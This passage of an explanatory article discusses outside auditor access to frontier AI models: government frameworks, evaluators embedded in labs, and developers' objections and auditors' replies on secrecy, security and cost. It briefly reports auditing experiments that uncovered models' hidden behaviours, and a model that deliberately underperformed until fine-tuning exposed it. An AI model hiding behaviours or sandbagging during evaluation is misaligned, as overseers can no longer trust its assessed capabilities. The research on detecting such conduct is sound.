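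A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the access includes model internals or only inputs and outputs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Evaluators working there could use gradients without taking the weights away. But permission to enter a building and question staff does not include permission to run code on a model, so a law would have to grant that separately.

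Anthropic has voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, September 2026). This could help evaluators check whether the company follows its own rules. They could have this access without access to gradients, or the reverse.

### Developers' objections and auditors' replies

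Developers object that access could expose their trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and leaked details of a safety filter's weaknesses could help attackers. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, since companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. The comparison is fair for knowledge of a design, but it's less reassuring about hacking, because each outside organisation that stores audit results is another target for intruders.

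Some in the industry also object that unrestricted access goes far beyond normal practice, in which developers select a few assessors and impose strict terms. Supporters of wider access can accept strict terms and still object to developers choosing the assessors. Assessors have a reason to avoid embarrassing a developer that chose them and can end the arrangement at will.

Another objection is that internal access is unnecessary. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. In the recent auditing experiments, the best black-box tools found more hidden behaviours than the tools that read activations, which gives the claim some support. But fine-tuning exposed an underperforming model that prompting had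 missed.

Security reviews, legal agreements and custom interfaces also take up staff time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests using common standards and appointing one person at each company to coordinate audits. It concludes that developers can probably manage both the security risks and the workload, as companies in other industries do.

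The papers making this case are not fully independent, because Casper co-wrote two of them and Tlaie co-wrote one of those two as well as the study of remote audits. They also rely mainly on comparisons with finance, nuclear inspection and ordinary computer security. The finance comparison is imperfect because enough gradients might help someone rebuild part of a model, while an auditor can't rebuild a company from its spreadsheets. A more direct test would be to pay skilled attackers to extract weights and find suffixes through a gradient interface to a large model, under the limits a real audit would have. Comparing their results with those of a second group that had only output probabilities would measure the added risk.
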